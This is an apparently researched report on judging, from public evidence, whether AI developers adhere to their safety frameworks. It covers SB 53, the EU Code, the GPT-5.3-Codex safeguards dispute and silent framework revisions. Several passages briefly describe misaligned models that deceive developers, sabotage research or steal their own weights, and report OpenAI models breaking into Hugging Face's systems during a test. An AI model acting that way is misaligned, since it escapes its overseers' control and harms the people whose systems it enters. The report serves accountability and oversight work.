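# Judging from Public Evidence Whether AI Developers Follow Their Safety Frameworks

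## What safety frameworks promise and what outsiders can see

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a set level of danger. These risks include help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and a system escaping its developer's control. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each framework gives outsiders a standard, written by the developer itself, for judging the developer's conduct. A developer adheres to its framework when it does what the version in force at the time requires. Outsiders have to judge adherence from public material because most of the work a framework governs happens inside the company.

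METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025.

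All twelve documents describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. But by METR's count, only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven commit the developer to testing that tries to measure a model's full abilities. The same conduct can therefore violate one company's framework and be consistent with another's.

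### One rule from threshold to disclosure

The rule on biological and chemical weapons in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is public and which METR quotes, starts from a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a framework requires a response. OpenAI set its "High" threshold at the point where a model can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. Novices are defined as anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and "counterfactual" means in comparison with what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

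OpenAI then has to test whether a new model crosses the threshold, and outsiders do not see this testing directly. No company can ask novices to build a weapon, so developers use substitutes. METR describes questions that biologists help to design, and "uplift trials", which assess how much access to a model helps novices. The results depend heavily on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can score below the threshold. Outsiders cannot judge how thorough the elicitation was unless the developer publishes the details.

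Next, somebody decides what the results mean, also in private. The High threshold contains no number, so people have to judge whether a model's help is "meaningful". That judgement can be cautious. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. But there is also pressure the other way. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but outsiders have no direct way to check.

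If OpenAI judges that a model has reached High, the rule forbids release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and requires security controls during development. Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harm from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users, limiting access, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. Once a model is on sale, anyone can try to get past its refusals, but outsiders can't inspect the monitoring or the security around the weights.

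Disclosure comes last, usually in a system card (some developers call it a model card), a public document on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. The developer writes it, so readers learn about the private steps only from the party under scrutiny.

### What the law now requires

Accounts differ on whether safety frameworks are voluntary. They began that way, and in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management initiatives as voluntary, but noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The statutes settle much of this question for the largest developers.

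California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every "large frontier developer" to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. These developers are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

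The same statute requires a large developer to publish certain information by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which third parties took part, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. It can include these summaries in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

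California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties, but lets the company decide what to say about each. A company can also make voluntary commitments outside the document it publishes to comply with the law. Gallagher writes that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. Breaking the voluntary policy would not automatically violate the statute, but a misleading statement about it still might, because SB 53 also bars materially misleading claims about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general.

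In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. The signatories listed in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Meta, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires signatories to create a framework, implement it and keep it up to date (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A signatory that departs from its framework therefore weakens its main evidence of compliance with the Act, whereas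 in California the departure is itself an offence.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's wording closely, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Earlier text had allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

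None of this lets the public see the tests themselves. California's legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. In Europe, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted frameworks and their reports on each model, which they may redact only where national security law requires it. They publish summarised versions of both "as necessary", according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025). A regulator may therefore know whether a developer complied when the public cannot tell from the published record.

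### Four questions that people confuse

People who argue publicly about frameworks tend to conflate four questions that can have different answers: whether the framework is adequate, whether the developer followed it, whether the developer documented that it did, and whether the model is safe.

The European Code explicitly separates adequacy from adherence. Samwald and colleagues specify that a signatory reviewing its framework must assess whether the measures suit the risks, and must separately identify any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework because Anthropic designed that document to be easy to pass. If so, a finding of full adherence would be accurate but would offer little reassurance that the framework is adequate.

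Even when a test result is public, people can disagree about whether a developer followed its framework, because they disagree about what a rule covers. The framework xAI published in August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. The score also does not establish whether the model was dangerous. A developer can break its framework without hurting anyone by skipping a required test on a harmless model, and it can run every required test properly on a model whose dangerous ability the tests miss.

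### The evidence and the people who gather it

Besides frameworks and system cards, this report often refers to three other sources. A risk report is a published document, not tied to any one release, in which a developer argues that the risk from its models is at a stated level. An outside evaluator is an organisation that a developer allows to test a model or review its safety documents. A post-release test is one that outsiders run on a publicly available model without the developer's cooperation.

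| Evidence | Who produces it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Framework text and past versions | Developers; watchdogs and web archives keep old copies | What the developer had to do |
| Release dates | Developers and the press | When a duty fell due |
| System cards and risk reports | Developers | Tests, decisions and safeguards, in the developer's account |
| Outside evaluators' statements | METR, government institutes, private testing firms | The quality of the tests and of the reasoning |
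| Post-release tests | Academics, security researchers, hobbyists | Abilities and visible safeguards |
| Incident accounts | Developers, victims, authorities, journalists | Whether safeguards held in use |
| Press reports, leaks and staff departures | Journalists, current and former employees | Private tests and decisions |
| Missing documents | Observers who notice the gap | Disclosure, and sometimes the step behind it |

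Developers revise their frameworks and do not always disclose what they changed, which complicates the framework row. *Silent Revision* (2026) tries to measure this problem.

A small number of groups do most of the monitoring. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a tracker called Watchtower that records changes to AI companies' safety policies and what it considers violations of them. Gallagher's article draws on this work and argues for tougher rules, so it is best read as advocacy. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman set up the website AI Lab Watch to assess what leading developers do about safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes graded comparisons of the companies. METR compares frameworks and also works as an outside evaluator, which gives it access and a working relationship with the companies that the other groups lack.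 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, are among the specialist writers who read the documents closely and debate them in public.

### Why an undocumented step is hard to judge

Most public evidence is compatible with both adherence and breach. What matters is how much better it fits one than the other, and the likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the developer broke its framework, divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the developer followed it. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

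odds of a breach after the evidence = odds of a breach before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a developer skipped a required test, and then finds that the system card does not mention the test. Suppose also that cards omit the test in 90% of cases where the developer skipped it and in 30% of cases where the developer ran it (these rates are invented). The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The omission is a reason to ask questions, but a breach is still less likely than not.

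Now suppose that developers who run the test almost always report it, so that only 2% of their cards omit it. The ratio becomes 45 and the probability of a breach about 92%. The card is the same in both examples, and the results differ only because of how often developers who follow the rule report the test, which outsiders often do not know. If those developers never reported this kind of test, a card would be about as likely to omit it whether or not it was run, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from the omission.

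A real example is Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had conducted "additional safety evaluations", and a week after the update Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, who describes the case, infers that users had been working with an unannounced new model for seven days. The jump in score makes it hard to argue that no evaluation was due. But the public record is consistent with Google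 having done what its framework required, if the additional evaluations took place before launch and covered the right risks.

SB 53 should make such gaps stronger evidence of a breach, because a large developer that follows the law will normally publish a summary of its assessments. But the duty applies only to new or "substantially modified" models, and under the AGORA text, each developer describes in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough. An observer therefore has to show that a summary was due under the developer's own criteria before treating its absence as a warning sign.

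## Turning framework text into duties that can be checked

A safety framework mixes promises with forecasts, definitions and statements of purpose. To judge whether a developer followed its framework, an observer must first find the sentences that oblige the developer to do something and work out what each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, includes the line "We build for safety at every step" on its first page. This describes an attitude, so no evidence could show that OpenAI broke it.

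### The parts of a duty

A duty that can be checked has an actor, a trigger, a required act and a deadline, and it may have exceptions. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated April 15, 2025, contains a testing rule that splits easily into these parts. Before deploying any "covered" model, OpenAI must run a set of automated tests on it and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The actor is OpenAI, and the trigger is a plan to deploy a covered model. The required acts are running the tests and submitting the report, and the deadline is deployment.

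That sentence lists no exceptions, but other parts of the document do. A separate section defines a deployment as "covered" if it is new or updated, has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and poses risks that no existing safeguards report addresses. A footnote adds that a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases. Someone who read only the testing rule could accuse OpenAI of skipping tests on a model the rule never covered.

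The remedy is to trace every term in the sentence through the whole document, including footnotes, tables and appendices, and to record any missing part as missing. Filling the gap with what a careful developer would do changes the question from whether the developer followed its framework to whether the framework is adequate.

Some exceptions make it easier for outsiders to check compliance. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. Without that acknowledgement, it cannot use this exception to excuse weaker safeguards. Other provisions make a breach harder to establish. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can reject them, accept the remaining risk or decide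 without the group. A leaked memo showing that the company's leaders had overruled the group would therefore not by itself show that they broke the framework.

### Wording that outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can most easily check a promise to publish something specific. Numbers and dates also help if outsiders can observe what they refer to. Outsiders could compare xAI's 50% limit on the MASK honesty benchmark with a published score, though they then disagreed about which models the limit covered. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is also numerical, but only OpenAI has the records to measure it. The threshold is a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

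| Wording in OpenAI's framework | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish capability evaluations for each tracked category | Whether the system card contains them | Whether the published summary is fair |
| Review the framework "at least once a year" | The date of the latest version | Whether a review that changed nothing took place |
| Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Whether OpenAI reports that its advisory group found them sufficient | Whether they are sufficient |
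| Threshold decisions reflect "holistic judgment" | Published scores and stated reasons | How decision-makers weighed them |
| Outside testing if OpenAI deems that a deployment warrants it | Whether the card names outside testers | Whether OpenAI considered the question properly |
| The advisory group "may" seek independent expert opinion | Nothing, because "may" creates no duty | Whether the group considered it |

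"Sufficiently minimize" matters most of these phrases because it is the standard for releasing a model that has reached the High threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month as the framework, objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right standard at any level of danger, so readers cannot tell from the phrase how much assurance OpenAI requires. An appendix to the framework lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but OpenAI says the list is not definitive. A critic who finds the safeguards weak can therefore argue that they are inadequate, but needs something more to allege a breach, because under the framework people inside OpenAI decide what is sufficient.

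Even when a framework's wording is vague, an observer can check whether the assigned body made the required finding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the Safety Advisory Group found the company's safeguards against cyber misuse sufficient, which documents the step, though only on OpenAI's word. A developer may also concede that it has not met its own standard, in which case outsiders do not have to define "sufficient" themselves.

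Some of this vagueness is reasonable because tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI says it introduced, rebuilt or extended its cybersecurity tests in April, July, August and November 2025 and in February 2026. A pass mark written into the framework in April 2025 would soon have been out of date. This explains why a framework might leave out benchmark scores, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving readers unsure which conditions trigger a duty, since OpenAI could have stated those in a sentence.

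### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks with tools. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. The system card's introduction describes the decision as "activating the associated safeguards".

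The framework lists those safeguards in a table whose columns give the capability threshold, the associated risk and the safeguards for each category of risk. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The column contains no condition about autonomy.

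That condition appears in the neighbouring column on risks, which first describes attackers using a model to automate and scale up cyberattacks. It then says that models that could bypass OpenAI's technical restrictions, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

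A second table covers abilities that OpenAI is still researching, including long-range autonomy. If a model has this ability and has also reached High or Critical in any tracked category, the potential response listed is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report. A safeguards report sets out how severe harm could happen, what protects against it, how well the protections work and what risk remains.

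In the system card's section on internal deployment, OpenAI made three statements that bear on these rules:

- **Monitoring:** The company had been monitoring models used internally for five months, and the system had grown to cover all internal use of Codex through standard setups. But it checked activity after the fact. OpenAI wrote that it therefore did not protect against harm in a way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.
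- **Autonomy tests:** OpenAI had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the benchmark TerminalBench. It said that it did not yet have evidence that the model possessed the autonomy needed to steal its own weights or sabotage research.
- **Wording:** OpenAI had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High cyber capability alone triggered the misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only when that capability occurred together with long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

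The Midas Project, the watchdog that runs the Watchtower tracker, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI had deployed a model without the required misalignment safeguards. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the framework's wording was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

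OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and that the watchdog had misread the framework. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process. The spokesperson added that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

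Three outside readers rejected this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the criteria, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. Gallagher reports that Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, also found the language clear. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and argues that even if the duty required both abilities, OpenAI could not rule out high autonomy and so should have treated the model as having it.

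### Testing both readings against the text

The Midas Project and OpenAI agree that the duty, when it applies, requires OpenAI to have misalignment safeguards that meet the High standard. They disagree about what triggers it. The Midas Project holds that High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment are enough, while OpenAI holds that the model must also have long-range autonomy.

Splitting the duty into parts also shows two possible defences that OpenAI does not appear to have used. It could have said that it only treated the model as High and never found that the model had crossed the threshold, but that would be in tension with its statement that it was activating the associated safeguards. It could also have said that its internal deployment was not "large-scale", which the framework does not define. That would have been awkward too, because Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI developers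 saying that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment.

The deadline depends on when large-scale internal use began, and OpenAI has not published that date. The public release on February 5 prompted the complaint, but it is the wrong date for checking this duty.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a risk described beside it. The only risk in that row that misalignment safeguards clearly address is the one that depends on long-range autonomy. Under the framework, staff are also meant to choose safeguards by first identifying plausible ways the risk could arise in a given deployment. If a model cannot act autonomously for long, they might reasonably find no such way.

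Evidence that the wording was unclear also predates the dispute. In April 2025, ten months before the release, Stein-Perlman wrote that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy. Stein-Perlman was sharply critical of OpenAI and had no reason to invent a defence for it. This makes it hard to accept Calvin, Adler and Mowshowitz's claim that the text is unambiguous.

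But an ambiguous text can still favour one side, and three features of this one favour The Midas Project.

The safeguards column already limits the misuse safeguards to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. If the drafters had also wanted to limit the misalignment safeguards to autonomous models, that column was the natural place to do it.

The table of research categories already covers models that combine long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category, including cybersecurity. If the cybersecurity row had the same trigger, it would add little. OpenAI could answer that the research table lists only "potential" responses, while the cybersecurity row makes the response firm. That is reasonable, but it does not explain why the firm version leaves out the autonomy condition.

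The strongest evidence for The Midas Project's reading is in an appendix on how OpenAI might show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. The appendix lists the claim "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. This makes sense if, as The Midas Project reads it, the duty applies to every model with High cyber capability, because OpenAI could then meet the duty by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, the duty would never apply to a model that cannot act autonomously, so the claim would have almost no use. The appendix does not settle the matter, since OpenAI calls it illustrative and companies draft policies less tightly than legislatures draft statutes, but The Midas Project's reading fits the document better as a whole.

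### What each reading implies about adherence

If The Midas Project is right about the trigger, OpenAI probably broke its framework. The company conceded that its monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report. It could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy instead, but the appendix calls for evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously, and OpenAI said it had no robust ones.

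Some doubt remains because the Safety Advisory Group's records are private. The group might have accepted the substitute tests as meeting the misalignment standard, and OpenAI could then argue that it had complied in substance. But OpenAI publicly argued that the standard did not apply, which would be an odd defence if the group had found that the company met it.

If OpenAI is right about the trigger, the public record doesn't establish whether OpenAI followed its framework. That depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and there is little evidence that it lacked this ability. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that it could not rule out that the model could automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. That ability is close to the framework's example of long-range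 autonomy, a cyberattack that no human directs. The two are not identical, because a person could still direct an automated operation, and the definition of long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it.

OpenAI applied safeguards for cyber capability because it could not rule out that the capability was High. It had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on the lack of evidence for that ability and did not apply safeguards. Mowshowitz objects to this inconsistency. The objection is a sound criticism of OpenAI's caution but a weaker argument that OpenAI breached its framework. The framework does not require OpenAI to treat an ability as present whenever OpenAI cannot rule it out, and leaves that decision to "holistic judgment". Long-range autonomy is also a research category and so has no High threshold.

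On The Midas Project's reading, OpenAI must show that the model lacks autonomy before using it widely inside the company. But on OpenAI's reading, the duty begins only when the company concludes that the model has autonomy, which it may never do without a robust test.

Later events have not resolved this. After OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said in July 2026 that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy, and he asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Those models were newer, so their conduct is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

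### Who could settle it

Everyone the framework authorizes to interpret it works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The Safety Advisory Group oversees adherence, and the chief executive makes final decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected violations, and OpenAI promises to investigate the reports but not to publish the results. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve a dispute over the framework before a model ships.

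After release, California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53, and a court could then decide what the framework required. The state would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework binds OpenAI under the statute, since a company can publish a separate document for that purpose, as Anthropic did. Press coverage is inconsistent on this point. Nolan's February article describes OpenAI's commitments as legally binding in California, while Nolan's July article calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. If the statute does cover the framework, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading may not be a complete defence, because the law's good-faith exception protects a developer's statements about compliance, and the duty to follow the framework is separate.

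The Attorney General appears to have taken no public action on the allegation as of early December 2026. In February, the office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not comment on any investigation, including whether one existed. The lack of a lawsuit does not mean that the state has accepted OpenAI's reading, because the office may still be investigating, may have closed an investigation, or may never have opened one.

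The European Commission's AI Office could in principle ask whether OpenAI implemented its framework, because the company signed the Code of Practice. But the Commission's enforcement powers began six months after the model's release, and nothing public indicates that it has taken up this case.

Even a successful case in California might have mixed effects. Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI broke the law, but points out that the state would be punishing a company for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. Without the note in the system card, outsiders would have had much less evidence. To avoid the same trouble, a developer could write vaguer duties or disclose less about how it applies them. SB 53 also allows a more honest option. As Johnston told Nolan, a company may change its plan as needed, provided that it does not violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could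 have added the autonomy condition to its framework before it deployed the model.

The company has been slow to publish the clearer wording it promised. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework more than six months after the release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) said that a framework for documenting the safety of training runs was still in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its practices for models used internally. Clearer rules would help outsiders judge later models, but OpenAI's duties in February 2026 depend on the text in force when it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex internally.

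## Establishing which version of the framework applied

A developer can break only a rule that was in force when it acted, and frameworks change often. By September 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, xAI five versions of its framework and Google DeepMind four, according to *Silent Revision*. Anyone who alleges non-adherence therefore has to quote the text that applied on the day the duty was due.

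Checking a developer against the wrong version of its framework can hide a breach. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had finished three days late, and in the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. Someone who checked those tests against the new version would find them on time.

Using the wrong version can also mislead readers about what a developer must do next. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its policy for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models. Until February 2026, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. If a model crossed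 it, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 introduced the doubling threshold with different consequences, including outside review of some risk reports. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. A reader therefore needs the version in force in November to work out what the announcement committed Anthropic to.

### Recovering the text

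The first step is to list every version of the framework. For *Silent Revision*, Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute began with the developers' own framework pages, then read their announcements and the Internet Archive's captures. Policy trackers such as The Midas Project's Watchtower also help because they include edits that companies did not announce. Zhu used trackers to find possible versions but never as the only evidence that one existed. Zhu also did not treat a gap in the numbering as proof of a missing version.

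The next step is to determine which version applied on a given date. Some developers state when each version takes effect. Where they don't, archived copies can narrow down the date, but each capture shows only what the page contained when it was captured. If a developer released a model between two captures that differ, the archive alone is not enough to establish which version applied.

Observers should save each file and record its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Two people whose copies have the same hash can be confident that they hold the same document. Different hashes show only that the files differ, and the difference may be as small as a comma.

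This check matters because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most were harmless. Google DeepMind, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's name, and Microsoft repaired broken text. But Meta changed the substance of version 1.1 of its framework by March 28, 2025, less than two months after publishing it, so a critic who cites that version has to specify which file. The original file covered models that would match or exceed the most advanced ones, while the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. Meta also reworded the condition that would stop it from releasing a model.

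Once an observer has the right files, they can compare them line by line. Some developers publish a redline, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion, and free software can produce one from any two texts. A redline shows new punctuation and renumbered sections alongside changes of substance, so the observer still has to trace each commitment from the old version to the new one. A commitment that seems to be missing may have moved to another document.

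The developer's own description of its changes is best read last, because it can leave readers with little reason to look for loosened thresholds. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Its 2025 revision refers only to "historical rates", which removes both the number and the baseline years, yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

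### How much developers leave out of their accounts

*Silent Revision* is the first attempt to measure this problem across the industry. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. A commitment was any statement in which a developer bound itself to a practice, however weakly. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result.

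Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was announced if someone reading only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

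strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Developers published accounts of what changed in eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 unannounced. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, was 64% (252/392). The lenient rate, which excludes them, was 30% (118/392).

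| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

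Longer accounts were not much more informative. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to have lower rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of the pattern. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share is 70% without the changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Both figures leave out 173 new commitments, so they do not show that the frameworks became weaker overall.

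Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of the commitment in both cases, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they had weakened it.

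The figures depend on difficult judgements, many made by language models. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding. Zhu individually checked 244 of the 710 results, accepted the rest after a spot check, and later reviewed 249 on which repeat runs had disagreed. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample, but their agreement with Zhu on which changes were announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

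Zhu's review of the disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to cite. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, but this probably does not explain the finding about weakening, because that share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out.

Zhu also warns that leaving a change out of a changelog does not show intent to hide it. The people who write a changelog may describe a revision by its main themes and overlook individual commitments. That would not explain why weakenings are harder to spot, but staff may be keener to describe the new measures they have worked on. An observer can fairly write that a developer's changelog omits a change, but needs other evidence, such as an internal message, to write that the developer hid it.

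California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification for the change, within thirty days. The European Code of Practice asks for a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet either requirement with a general description, and Zhu argues that the law should require a list of every material change and its direction.

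### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

The revision with the most material changes in Zhu's study is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Of the 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, 4 strengthened a commitment, and 26 were additions. Anthropic published redlines for version 2.2 and for each of the four versions that followed 3.0, but not for 3.0.

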